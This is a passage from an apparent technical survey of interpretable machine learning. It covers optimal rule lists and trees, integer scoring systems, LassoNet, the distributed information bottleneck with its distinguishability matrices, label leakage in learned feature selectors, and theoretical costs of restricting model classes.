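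GOSDT (*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, 2020) gives the same kind of proof for trees. If the user stops it early, it reports how far its current tree could be from the optimum.

The proof of optimality applies only to the training data, the candidate rules and the chosen λ. An optimal list can still predict new cases badly, and it doesn't show what causes the outcome. The proof is useful for working out why a model is inaccurate. If a greedy tree is inaccurate, the cause could be the search or the restriction to small trees, but if an optimal tree is inaccurate, the search can't be the cause. Angelino and colleagues wanted such a proof because they doubted that predicting reoffending required a secret commercial formula.

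### Points instead of rules

A *scoring system* replaces rules with a few whole numbers that a person can add up. Rudin, Chen and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea, in which a patient whose total is above 1 should have a diagnostic test.

| | Points | The invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or older | 4 | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 | 0 |
| BMI of 30 or more | 2 | 2 |
| BMI of 40 or more | 2 | 0 |
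| Female | −6 | −6 |
| Total | | 0 |

The 64-year-old woman scores 0 and screens negative. If she developed hypertension, she would score 4 and screen positive. Hypertension adds four points to anyone's total, so the score has no interactions, but the yes-or-no result does. Among people under 60 with a BMI below 30, hypertension changes the result for a man, whose score rises from 0 to 4, but not for a woman, whose score rises from −6 to −2.

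A scoring system is an additive model with very simple shape functions. The function for BMI, for example, is a step function that rises from 0 to 2 at a BMI of 30 and to 4 at 40. The fitting algorithm minimises the average error plus a constant C times the number of nonzero coefficients, and every coefficient must be a small whole number, for example between −10 and 10.

Fitting a regression and rounding its coefficients is easy but can ruin the predictions. Rudin, Chen and colleagues give the example of a model with two large coefficients, 5.3 and 6.1, and many of about 0.3 or less. Rounding changes the large coefficients to 5 and 6 and the small ones to zero, so the small ones' combined effect is lost. Twenty features with coefficients of 0.3 could together have added 6 points, about as much as the largest feature.

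RiskSLIM, a program by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, searches directly for whole-number coefficients, so it doesn't need to round them. It uses its own version of branch-and-bound and can take up to an hour on data with thousands of cases and tens of features. Intensive care units use one of its scores, 2HELPS2B, to guide treatment.

Recent work changes the constraint or the objective of the search. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) limits the number of questions a user must answer. The two BMI items above would count as one question, since both need the same measurement. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) chooses the points that maximize *net benefit*, which is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false alarms, with false alarms weighted by how harmful they are. Choosing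 these points is also NP-hard.

### Removing features from a neural network

LassoNet applies the lasso's penalty to a neural network. Its prediction is a linear formula plus a network g that receives the same features:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_p x_p + g(x)

Training minimises

average error + λ × (|θ₁| + … + |θ_p|), subject to |W_jk| ≤ M × |θ_j|

where W_jk is the weight that connects feature j to unit k in the network's first layer. If the penalty reduces θ_j to zero, the constraint forces every W_jk for that feature to zero too, and the feature disappears from the whole model. With M = 0, the network receives nothing and only the lasso remains. With a very large M, the constraint hardly matters while θ_j is nonzero. The default is 10.

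Training begins with a network that uses all the features. The program then raises λ by a small percentage, adjusts the weights, and repeats until no features are left. This produces a series of models with fewer and fewer features, from which the analyst can choose. Lemhadri and colleagues found that working down from all the features gave better predictions than working up from a few. As a check, they added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 features of a housing data set. The model with the lowest test error used 13 features, 12 of which were real.

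The remaining features can interact in any way, so the reader learns which features the network uses but not how it uses them. The coefficient θ_j does not show a feature's effect, because the network can add to the linear part or cancel it. A feature that matters only in combination with others still needs a nonzero θ_j, so training penalizes the model for a linear effect it may not need.

LassoNet lies between a structural restriction and an information restriction. Like an information restriction, it lets the network combine its inputs freely, but Murphy and Bassett object that it can only include or exclude whole features. Shrinking a feature's weight doesn't limit the information the network receives about it. For example, if the hour of the day is divided by 100, the network can multiply it by 100 to recover it. If all 24 hours are equally common, the network therefore gets either log₂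 24 ≈ 4.58 bits about the hour or none.

### How much information a cutoff passes

Rules and scoring systems can use just part of the information in a feature. If a model uses a patient's BMI only to check whether it is at least 30, it receives one yes-or-no answer. The entropy of that answer measures how much information about BMI the model receives. It is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer, when the cutoff divides the patients in half. A cutoff that separates off 20% of patients gives −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.72 bits, and one that separates off 5% gives about 0.29 bits. If 1,000 patients all have different BMIs, a patient's exact BMI carries about 10 bits.

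The sleep apnoea score uses two BMI cutoffs, which create three groups and pass at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Age, hypertension and sex pass at most 1 bit each, so the information budget is at most 4.58 bits, the same as for the hour alone in LassoNet. Any model given only these answers, however complex, could distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 kinds of patient. The score restricts structure as well as information, because the points must be added together.

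Limiting the structure of a decision tree also limits the information it uses about its inputs. The prediction depends only on which leaf a case reaches, so a tree with nine leaves uses at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits about all its features jointly. Adding up the information for each feature separately can give a larger total, because a cutoff used on one branch may be irrelevant on another.

A cutoff also can only group neighbouring values, so a model needs several cutoffs to separate both rush hours from the rest of the day. It treats two values as either identical or completely distinct, while the graded compressions in Murphy and Bassett's method can separate them partially.

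### What the cutoffs discard

Cutoffs can seem arbitrary. In the sleep apnoea score, a BMI of 30 gets two more points than a BMI of 29.9, but the same number as a BMI of 39.9. The problem arises partly because many programs accept only yes-or-no features, so someone has to choose the cutoffs before the search begins. RiskSLIM and a faster successor, FasterRisk, both require this, according to *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026).

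A poor choice of cutoffs can spoil an otherwise optimal result. Heile and colleagues report that coarse cutoffs can hide accurate trees and make important features look unimportant. Offering the program every possible cutoff avoids this but greatly enlarges the search. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) note in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* that the running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

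Newer programs save time by using the order of a feature's values. ArborEnum, for example, looks for every tree whose score is close to the best, a collection called a Rashomon set. A tree's score is its number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf. In one hypothetical case, the limit is a score of 75, and the best tree that first splits at age 60 scores 85. Moving the cutoff to 61 sends only eight patients down a different branch, so it can remove at most eight errors. No tree that starts with the new cutoff can score below 77, so the program skips it without building any of those trees.

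Even with such shortcuts, Kiossou and colleagues say that exact search over continuous features is typically practical only to a depth of three or four. Their program starts with choices close to those of a greedy tree and gradually allows more departures from them, so it has a reasonable tree whenever the user stops it. When time was limited, it did better than an earlier exact method at depths four and five on medium-sized data sets.

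Two approaches need less computation because they use a simpler model to select candidate cutoffs. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) takes them from a boosted tree ensemble. On data about reoffending and credit, the resulting trees were about as accurate on new cases as those from a commercial optimal-tree program, and the method reached that accuracy faster. *biniLasso* (2025) creates many candidate cutoffs for each feature and uses a lasso penalty to remove most of them.

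Optimising for sparsity is still generally slow. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train.

None of this shows how much useful information a well-chosen cutoff discards, but FlagGAM provides some evidence. In classification, this additive model keeps at most one low and one high cutoff for each numerical feature. Zhao and Welsch also gave its yes-or-no flags to a random forest, which can combine them freely. The table compares the AUROC of the additive model and the random forest with that of XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that received the original features.

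| | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Heart disease | German credit | Adult income | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, added up | 0.848 | 0.988 | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.912 | 0.801 |
| Flags, random forest | 0.862 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.807 | 0.924 | 0.817 |
| Original features, XGBoost | 0.866 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.928 | 0.821 |

The additive version trails XGBoost by an average of 0.021. The random forest trails by only 0.004, even though it receives at most log₂ 3 bits about any numerical feature. On these data sets, most of the loss seems to come from adding the flags up rather than from reducing the features to flags. However, the forest is much harder to read than a list of points.

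All six outcomes are yes-or-no, which suits cutoffs. Predicting a quantity is harder, since a tree with four leaves can predict only four house prices. Cutoffs can be an advantage when the data contain mistakes. If a clerk enters the 64-year-old patient's age as 640, her sleep apnoea score is still 0, while a linear formula would multiply the error by the coefficient for age.

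## A flexible model with an information limit on each input

The distributed information bottleneck combines compressed features freely, like the random forest that received FlagGAM's flags, but nobody chooses the groups of values beforehand, and the boundaries between groups can be gradual. Small neural networks learn to compress the features while another network learns to predict from the results.

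### Compressing the whole input

The method builds on the *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 2000. An *encoder* turns the input X into a message U, possibly with some randomness. The best encoder for predicting an outcome Y minimises

β × I(U; X) − I(U; Y)

The first term is the information the message carries about the input, and the second is the information it carries about the outcome. For example, an encoder that reduces the day of the week to "weekend" or "weekday" passes 0.863 of the day's 2.807 bits.

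The constant β sets how informative a bit about the input must be to be worth passing. With β = 0.1, it must supply more than 0.1 bits about the outcome. With β = 0, there is no reason to compress anything. Above β = 1, the best message is pure noise, because a message can't contain more information about the outcome than about the input it came from.

Mutual information is hard to calculate from data, since it depends on the probabilities of all the possible combinations of values. The *variational information bottleneck* replaces both terms with quantities that a neural network can minimise. Each training step works like this:

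1. The encoder, a neural network, turns the input into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. The program draws a random number from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. This number is the message. (In practice a message usually consists of several such numbers.)
3. A second network, the *decoder*, turns the message into a prediction.
4. The program adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error plus β times a penalty.

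The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution in step 2 with the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If every input produces the standard normal distribution, the penalty is zero and the message is noise unrelated to the input.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction error is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. Murphy and Bassett also allow squared error, which suits quantities such as bike rentals. β then weights information in bits against an error in different units, so the analyst has to find a sensible range of β values for each data set.

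### Why one bottleneck hides the source

Suppose the input is the hour and the kind of day, and the outcome follows Model B, the invented bike model with an interaction, with its four cases equally common. An encoder that receives both features but can send only one bit does best to send "busy" for the two cases with the most rentals, 3 p.m. on a day off and 8 a.m. on a working day, and "quiet" for the other two. Neither the hour nor the kind of day alone gives any information about this message, so we can't say how much of the bit came from each feature. The encoder combines the features before the bottleneck, so the information limit doesn't restrict how it combines them.

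Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, demonstrate the problem with seven black-and-white images, from simple stripes to a complicated pattern. The input is a position in the image and the outcome is the colour there. Half of each image is black, so the colour has an entropy of 1 bit. A single bottleneck produced nearly identical results for all seven images, because the encoder could work out the colour and send only that. The message lost its information at β = 1 for every image.

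The *distributed information bottleneck* gives each feature its own encoder. The hour's encoder receives only the hour, the temperature's encoder receives only the temperature, and the decoder receives all the messages together. Training minimises

average prediction error + β × (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_p)

where Dᵢ is the average penalty for feature i. The method comes from information theory, where it addresses what is known as the CEO problem. Murphy and Bassett explain it with several video cameras that each have to compress their own footage, without access to the footage from the others, before sending it to a central computer.

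On Model B, it now takes two bits to tell whether a case is busy, one for the hour and one for the kind of day. One of the seven images, a checkerboard, has the same structure. Its colour depends on one bit about the horizontal position and one about the vertical. Sending both bits adds a penalty of 2β and gains one bit about the colour, so it stops being worthwhile at β = 0.5. Murphy and Bassett's model dropped both bits at that value. For the striped images, which need only the horizontal position, the model kept one bit until β = 1 and never used the vertical position.

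The networks can be as large as the analyst likes. For tables of data, Murphy and Bassett used encoders with two layers of 128 units, messages of eight numbers per feature, and a decoder with two layers of 256 units. Encoders that received only a single raw number learned detailed patterns poorly, so each one also received sine waves of that number at several frequencies. These are functions of the same feature, so they add no new information.

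### What the penalty measures

For a message made of one number, the penalty is

D = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in nats. Dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts it to bits.

For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether it is a working day, the encoder could use a mean of +2 for yes and −2 for no, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The penalty is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.318 nats, or about 3.3 bits, even though a yes-or-no feature contains at most 1 bit.

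The extra 2.3 bits are not information about the feature. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, give the identity that explains them, which we can rearrange as

average penalty = I(U; X) + (divergence of all messages, pooled together, from the reference)

In the example, the pooled messages cluster around −2 and +2, while the reference distribution has most of its probability near zero. The second term is never negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the information.

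Training removes some of this excess. The decoder can separate the two codes just as well if μ and σ shrink by the same factor, and the penalty is smallest when μ² + σ² = 1. For the codes above, this means μ = ±0.97 and σ = 0.24, which lowers the penalty to about 2.0 bits. In general, the lowest penalty for a pair of codes like this is ½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²).

To measure how well the decoder can separate two codes, Murphy and Bassett use the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, the overlap between two probability distributions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no message could come from both. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, it equals

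exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 8σ²)

For means of ±2 and σ = 0.5, the overlap is exp(−16/2) = exp(−8), or about 0.0003, so the decoder can almost always tell yes from no. The table gives results for other codes, assuming yes and no are equally common. The last column shows how often the best possible guess from the message would be wrong.

| μ/σ | Lowest penalty (bits) | Actual information (bits) | Overlap | Wrong guesses |
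|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.003% |

The penalty is close to the true information when little information gets through, and about twice as high when the two values are almost perfectly distinct. If a reported budget of 4 bits is a sum of penalties, the true information is therefore at most 4 bits. Murphy and Bassett (2023), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, still train with the penalty but measure the information separately afterwards, using upper and lower bounds that differ by about 0.01 bits. The paper's Bikeshare results use the penalty itself.

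### One training run, many models

An analyst doesn't have to choose β. Training starts with β close to zero, so the networks can learn the relationship with almost no restriction. The program then raises β steadily until no information passes and the model makes the same prediction for every case. For tables of data, Murphy and Bassett raised it from 0.00002 to 2. On Bikeshare this took 100,000 training steps and a couple of minutes on one consumer graphics card.

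Along the way, the program records the prediction error and the penalty for each feature. This produces a family of models, each with a different information budget. A feature can fade out gradually, unlike in LassoNet's series of models.

To show what happens during a run, Murphy and Bassett simulated 10,000 cases in which two treatments, A and B, affected a yes-or-no outcome, with A having the larger effect. In the models with the smallest budgets, the codes for "A" and "not A" were already separate, while those for "B" and "not B" still overlapped. These separated only at larger budgets, and the error then levelled off at the amount due to uncertainty that neither treatment could explain.

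Other researchers insert a bottleneck into a trained network to explain it post hoc. Zhu and colleagues criticise this approach because the explanation depends heavily on β, and because random noise can lead the optimisation to different answers on different runs. Reporting results across the whole range of β largely solves the first problem. The second could also affect the distributed method, which trains with random noise too. Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that the variational objective doesn't guarantee the best possible compression. It therefore seems wise to repeat the run a few times before relying on the details of a grouping.

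### Reading a distinguishability matrix

Murphy and Bassett calculate the overlap between the codes for every pair of values and display the results as a *distinguishability matrix*. Unlike the number of bits, the matrix shows which values the model can tell apart. In the invented example below for the season, 1 means the model can't separate two seasons at all and 0 means it separates them perfectly.

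| Hard grouping | Autumn | Winter | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Winter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Summer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal is always 1, because a value can't be distinguished from itself. The other entries form two blocks. The model receives only whether the season belongs to the colder or the warmer half of the year. If the seasons are equally common, that information amounts to 1 bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question.

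A *soft grouping* can also pass exactly 1 bit. Suppose there are four signals, and each season is sent as one of two, chosen with equal probability. Autumn uses signals 1 and 2, winter 2 and 3, spring 3 and 4, and summer 4 and 1. The four signals are equally common overall, so the signal has 2 bits of entropy. One bit comes from the random choice between a season's two signals, and the other is information about the season.

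| Soft grouping | Autumn | Winter | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model can always tell winter from summer, but it sometimes confuses winter with autumn or spring. No decision tree can reproduce this soft grouping. Murphy and Bassett say that people tend to imagine one bit as a yes-or-no question and may therefore misread a soft grouping. In their Bikeshare model, the soft grouping of the days of the week mainly separated weekends from weekdays, and the other pairs of days were distinguishable to various degrees.

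A continuous feature, such as temperature, has too many values to label in the matrix. Murphy and Bassett draw 1,000 values from the data and sort them. A cutoff then appears as two solid squares along the diagonal, and a gradual distinction appears as a band along the diagonal that fades with distance from it. Readers also need to check the scale, because the 2022 matrices for Bikeshare use 1 for indistinguishable values, as above, but the 2023 paper on complex systems uses 0 for indistinguishable values and 1 for fully distinguishable ones.

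### Bike rentals at four budgets

With a total of 2 bits for all 12 Bikeshare features, the model used most of that information on the hour of the day, which it divided into commuting times, the middle of the night, and everything else. It also partly distinguished hot weather from cold using the apparent temperature (how warm the air feels). It used no information about the season or whether it was a working day.

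At 4 bits, the model began to take into account whether it was a working day and to distinguish the morning commute from the evening one. By then it predicted about as well as additive models.

At 8 and 16 bits, the model used nearly all of the hour's 4.58 bits, which leaves about 3.4 bits of the 8-bit budget for the other 11 features. It also made finer distinctions between temperatures and separated winter from the warmer seasons. At even larger budgets, most of the matrices approached a diagonal, meaning the model could tell every value from every other.

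An analyst can use this sequence to decide what data to collect and where to look for interactions. For a rough forecast, the hour, in three groups, and an approximate temperature could be enough. The kind of day became useful at the same budget at which the model separated the two commutes, which is consistent with an interaction between the hour and the working day. It is also consistent with two separate effects that happened to become useful enough to include at about the same budget.

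Murphy and Bassett compared the matrices with the curves of a neural additive model. The curve for the hour had the same three divisions as the 2-bit matrix. The curves for temperature and apparent temperature contradicted each other, which they attribute to interactions that the additive model couldn't represent. Concurvity is another possible explanation, since the two features are nearly duplicates.

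An information penalty discourages the model from using duplicate features, because sending the same fact through two encoders increases the penalty. But this makes a small budget for a feature ambiguous. The model may ignore the actual temperature because warmth doesn't help with the prediction, or because the apparent temperature already provides the same information.

### What the matrices leave out

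At full accuracy, both invented bike models, A without an interaction and B with one, require the exact hour and the kind of day, so they have the same 2-bit budget and the same two matrices. The matrices therefore can't show whether working days increase or reduce rentals, or whether the effect depends on the hour.

Murphy and Bassett write that they can't say how the Bikeshare model used its information, and that the method can't support claims such as "changing input A to input B changes output C to output D". They suggest using it alongside methods that show how features affect the output, perhaps on the smaller set of features it identifies. For example, an analyst could fit an additive model with pair terms using the hour, the working day and the apparent temperature.

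If two hours have an overlap of exactly 1 in the matrices, swapping them can't change the average prediction. This guarantee weakens quickly below 1. Two codes of equal width with an overlap of 0.99 would look the same on most plots, but a decoder could give them average probabilities that differ by up to 11 percentage points. The matrix alone doesn't rule out such a large difference, although training makes it unlikely unless the difference improves the predictions.

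### Different divisions of the same picture

Someone also has to decide what counts as one feature. Murphy and Bassett illustrate this with the *Mona Lisa*. The input is a position in the painting, the outcome is the colour at that position, and the model has to reproduce the painting with less and less information about the position. They divided the position into parts in several ways:

- With separate horizontal and vertical coordinates, the painting turned into rectangular blocks of colour that became coarser as β rose. The vertical coordinate lasted longer, so it explains more of the colour.
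- With positions along six axes at different angles, most of the information was redundant. The model eventually relied on two of the axes, and the blocks became diamonds.
- With distances from four fixed points, the simplified pictures had a different character again.
- With the position left whole, which is the ordinary information bottleneck, the picture kept its layout while its colours deteriorated.

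Which information mattered most depended on how the input was divided, even though the data stayed the same. One of the seven black-and-white images was a square with a slanted boundary between black and white. Although the image looks simple, horizontal and vertical coordinates describe it inefficiently, because the boundary's position along one axis depends on the position along the other. As β rose, the model eventually stopped using the vertical coordinate and predicted a horizontal gradient from black to white.

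Tables of data have the same problem. If a hospital records BMI, one bit is enough to show whether it is at least 30. If the hospital records height and weight separately, a BMI of 30 corresponds to 76.8 kg for someone 1.60 m tall and 97.2 kg for someone 1.80 m tall. The encoder for weight doesn't receive the height, so it has to pass on enough detail for every height. The same medical fact then takes more bits, split between two features.

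An analyst could also merge features. If the hour and the working day became one feature with 48 values, a single encoder could send "rush hour on a working day" as one message. This takes less information, but it hides the interaction inside the encoder, as the single bottleneck did with Model B. A reader could still look up which combinations the model groups together in the merged feature's 48-row matrix, but if many features were merged, the matrix would soon become too large to read.

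Murphy and Bassett say that choosing how to divide the input requires expertise in the field, and they list this choice as one of the method's limitations. So we can compare two models' information budgets only if both models divide the input in the same way.

### Can the encoders hide the answer?

Some other methods that limit a model's inputs have a serious flaw. A *learned feature selector* is a network that looks at all the features of each case and chooses a few. A second network, trained together with the first, predicts from the chosen features alone. These features are supposed to explain the prediction.

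In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let its selector show the second network only one pixel from each image. The second network identified 96% of the digits correctly. One pixel reveals very little about a digit by itself, but the selector had already identified the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose. These images normally have 784 pixels, so a position can carry up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits.

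Jethani and colleagues prove that training encourages this. The best-scoring selector never shows more than one feature per case if the features determine the outcome exactly, there are at least as many features as possible outcomes, and the penalty rises with the number of features shown. They also find that selectors leave out features that determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, a heart scan may best predict death if the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. The selector can show the relevant image but never the troponin level, even though that level affected every prediction.

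*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this problem precisely. A selection *encodes* if knowing which features the selector chose helps to predict the outcome, even after we know those features' values. In the paper's example, a, b and c are coin tosses. If c is heads, the outcome matches a 90% of the time, and if c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. The selector shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails. Someone who knew only the value of a could predict the outcome with 70% accuracy, but someone who also knew that the selector had chosen to show a could infer that c was heads and reach 90%, even though the selector never shows c.

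Encoding is hard to detect after training. One approach is to retrain a predictor on the selected features, but *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that the new predictor can also learn the code. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, uses a predictor trained with features hidden at random, so the predictor can't learn to infer the answer from which features are hidden. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode. But if the selector may show only one feature, EVAL-X scores the coin selector higher than one that always shows c and so doesn't encode. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that explanations designed to encode the answer for film reviews could also pass the test, with an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7% from only ten words or word fragments.

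The distributed information bottleneck avoids the problem by design. A selector can encode the answer because it receives every feature. The hour's encoder receives only the hour, and its message depends on nothing else except random noise. Therefore

p(outcome | hour, message about the hour) = p(outcome | hour)

Once we know the hour, the message adds no information about the outcome or any other feature. The encoders train together with the decoder, so training can coordinate their codes, but each encoder receives only its own feature. In some experiments, Murphy and Bassett used one network to encode all the features. The restriction still holds there because the network processes one feature at a time.

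In the coin example, a distributed model can reach 90% accuracy only by passing all three coins, which takes 3 bits. The encoders for a and b can't alternate, because neither receives c. One of those bits is for c, the coin that the selector hid.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard by proving that a selector leaks no information if and only if its choice depends solely on the values of the features it shows. By this standard, a single-feature encoder can leak. Suppose the encoder for the hour sends the exact hour during the rush and noise at other times. The noise reveals that it isn't rush hour, even though the encoder has supposedly withheld the hour. However, the distributed method penalizes this information, and the matrix would show the quiet hours as indistinguishable from one another but distinct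 from the rush hours.

Correlated features are a more practical concern. If the budget for a patient's ethnicity is zero, the model received nothing through that encoder, but it may still be able to infer ethnicity from the patient's postcode. The budget measures how much information the model received from each column, and different columns may contain some of the same information.

A single column can also reveal the outcome by accident. If the table includes a patient number, a flexible enough encoder could memorise which training patients died and send that as one bit. The matrix would show two groups of patient numbers with no discernible pattern, and the predictions would fail on new patients. Encoding each feature separately doesn't prevent this, so the analyst has to remove such columns before training.

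## What theory says about the cost of each restriction

We can calculate exactly what an additive model loses when the features are independent and we measure accuracy by mean squared error. The terms of the functional ANOVA (main effects, pairwise interactions and so on) are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole function. The best additive model keeps the main effects, and its extra error is the variance of the interaction terms it drops.

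Model B, the invented bike model with an interaction, has main effects of ±12.5 bikes for the hour and ±62.5 for the kind of day, and a pair term of ±112.5. If its four cases are equally common, these terms have variances of 156, 3,906 and 12,656, for a total of about 16,719. An additive model leaves out the pair term, so it explains (156 + 3,906) / 16,719, or 24%, of the variance. Leaving out a feature removes the variance of every term that contains it. A model that uses only the hour therefore explains less than 1% of the variance, although the hour changes rentals by at least 200 bikes on either kind of day.

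More generally, let x₁ and x₂ be fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and let

y = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂

The three terms have variances of 1, 1 and c², so an additive model explains 2/(2 + c²) of the total variance, which is two thirds when c = 1 and one third when c = 2. If y = x₁x₂, an additive model explains none of the variance, because y averages zero at every value of x₁ and at every value of x₂.

How much accuracy an additive model loses depends on how common each combination of inputs is. Suppose 1% of patients take one drug and 1% independently take another. Taking both adds 100 points to a risk score, but taking either one alone adds nothing. The best additive model gives about 2 points to the one patient in 10,000 who takes both, an error of 98 points. Its root-mean-square error over all patients is only about 1 point, so an average measure of accuracy can hide large errors for a few people.

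Correlation between features also changes how much error a restriction adds. If x₁ and x₂ agree 90% of the time, their product is usually +1, and a model that always predicts the product's average has a mean squared error of 0.36 instead of 1.

An additive model can sometimes make yes-or-no predictions without error even when the inputs interact. If two inputs are each 0 or 1 and the answer is yes only when both are 1, a model that adds the inputs and predicts yes when the sum is above 1.5 is always right. No additive model is always right for *exclusive-or*, where the answer is yes when exactly one input is 1. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would both have to be below the threshold and those for (0, 1) and (1, 0) above it, but in an additive model the two pairs of scores have the same total. An additive model can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

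### Restricted models need less data

These calculations assume unlimited data. With limited data, a model also makes errors because it estimates its parameters from noisy outcomes, and a restricted model has fewer parameters to estimate.

Take 12 yes-or-no features, which have 4,096 combinations, and suppose the data contain ten cases of each. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the outcome. An unrestricted table averages the ten outcomes for each combination, so its estimation error is σ²/10. An additive model estimates only 13 numbers from the same 40,960 cases, and its estimation error is 13σ²/40,960, or about 0.0003σ². The additive model therefore predicts better if the interactions it drops have a total variance below about a tenth of the noise. With 1,000 cases per combination, that limit falls to about a thousandth. (Boosted trees and neural networks share information between similar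 cases, so they usually need less data than a table.)

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, extend this reasoning to any restriction on a classifier. They don't define interpretability. They assume that someone has marked some of the available classifiers as interpretable, and that the computer chooses whichever permitted classifier makes the fewest training errors. Its error on new cases is then

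(lowest error possible in the class) + (extra error from choosing with limited data)

Restricting the class can't reduce the first part. The second part has an upper bound roughly proportional to √(capacity / number of cases), where capacity is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. A restriction lowers this bound or leaves it unchanged. When there are far more cases than the larger class needs, a restriction can only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged. With a moderate amount of data, it can improve accuracy.

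The comparison is more favourable to complex models if the larger class contains an almost perfect classifier, because its extra error can then shrink with capacity / cases rather than √(capacity / cases). Ignoring constants, such a class with a capacity of 1,000 would have an extra error of 0.01 after 100,000 cases. A class with a capacity of 10 but no such classifier would have the same extra error, √(10/100,000) = 0.01. After a million cases, the extra error would be 0.001 for the complex class and 0.003 for the simple one.

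The analysis requires that what counts as interpretable doesn't depend on the training data. A limit of ten pair terms meets this condition because it is set before anyone sees the data, even if the software chooses the pairs afterwards. An analyst who fits several models and keeps the one with the most sensible curves violates the condition.

The analysis also assumes that the computer can find the best permitted model, and finding it may be the harder part. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss formulas with three groups of conditions joined by "or", such as the invented rule list for sleep apnoea. No algorithm can learn all of them in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

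The task becomes feasible if the computer may give its answer as a longer list of "or" statements that must all be true. The apnoea rules need four such statements, one of which is "60 or older, or male, or a BMI of at least 40". With 12 features there are up to 24³ = 13,824 candidate statements, and the upper bound on the data required also grows much faster with the number of features than for the shorter form. The two forms make identical predictions, but here the more readable one takes more computing time to learn.

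### The price depends on the definition

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) describes a model as a series of steps that a reader can follow, such as adding one coefficient to a formula or one split to a tree. The simplest measure of complexity is the number of steps. Under that measure, the price of interpretability is a curve showing the lowest error achievable with each number of steps.

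In their example, a formula predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. With both features standardized, the best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, and its mean squared error is 0.25. With no features, the error is 2.04. These figures imply that height alone, with its best coefficient of 1.27, gives an error of 0.42. Limiting the model to one coefficient therefore raises the error by 0.17.

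Heavier children tend to be older, so a negative coefficient for weight is confusing on its own. If a reader sees that coefficient first, the model at that step has an error of 4.74, which is worse than having no model. If we instead require every step to be as accurate as possible and don't let later steps revise earlier ones, height keeps its coefficient of 1.27, weight gets −0.18, and the error is 0.39. This formula also has two coefficients, but the stricter definition of interpretability adds 0.14 to its error. As Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge, any such increase in error applies only to a particular definition, data set and class of models.

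### Many good models

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when no accurate model is interpretable. Accurate models here are those whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Together they form the *Rashomon set*, and the *Rashomon ratio* is the set's share of the model class.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. They first assume that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If there are 100,000 complex models and 1% of them are accurate, a sample of 526 gives a 99% chance that the best simple model will perform almost as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are accurate, the sample needs 5,156 models.

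Simple models aren't a random sample, as they point out. All additive models lack interactions, for example. Another of their theorems replaces random sampling with two assumptions:

- A small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its error.
- Every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it.

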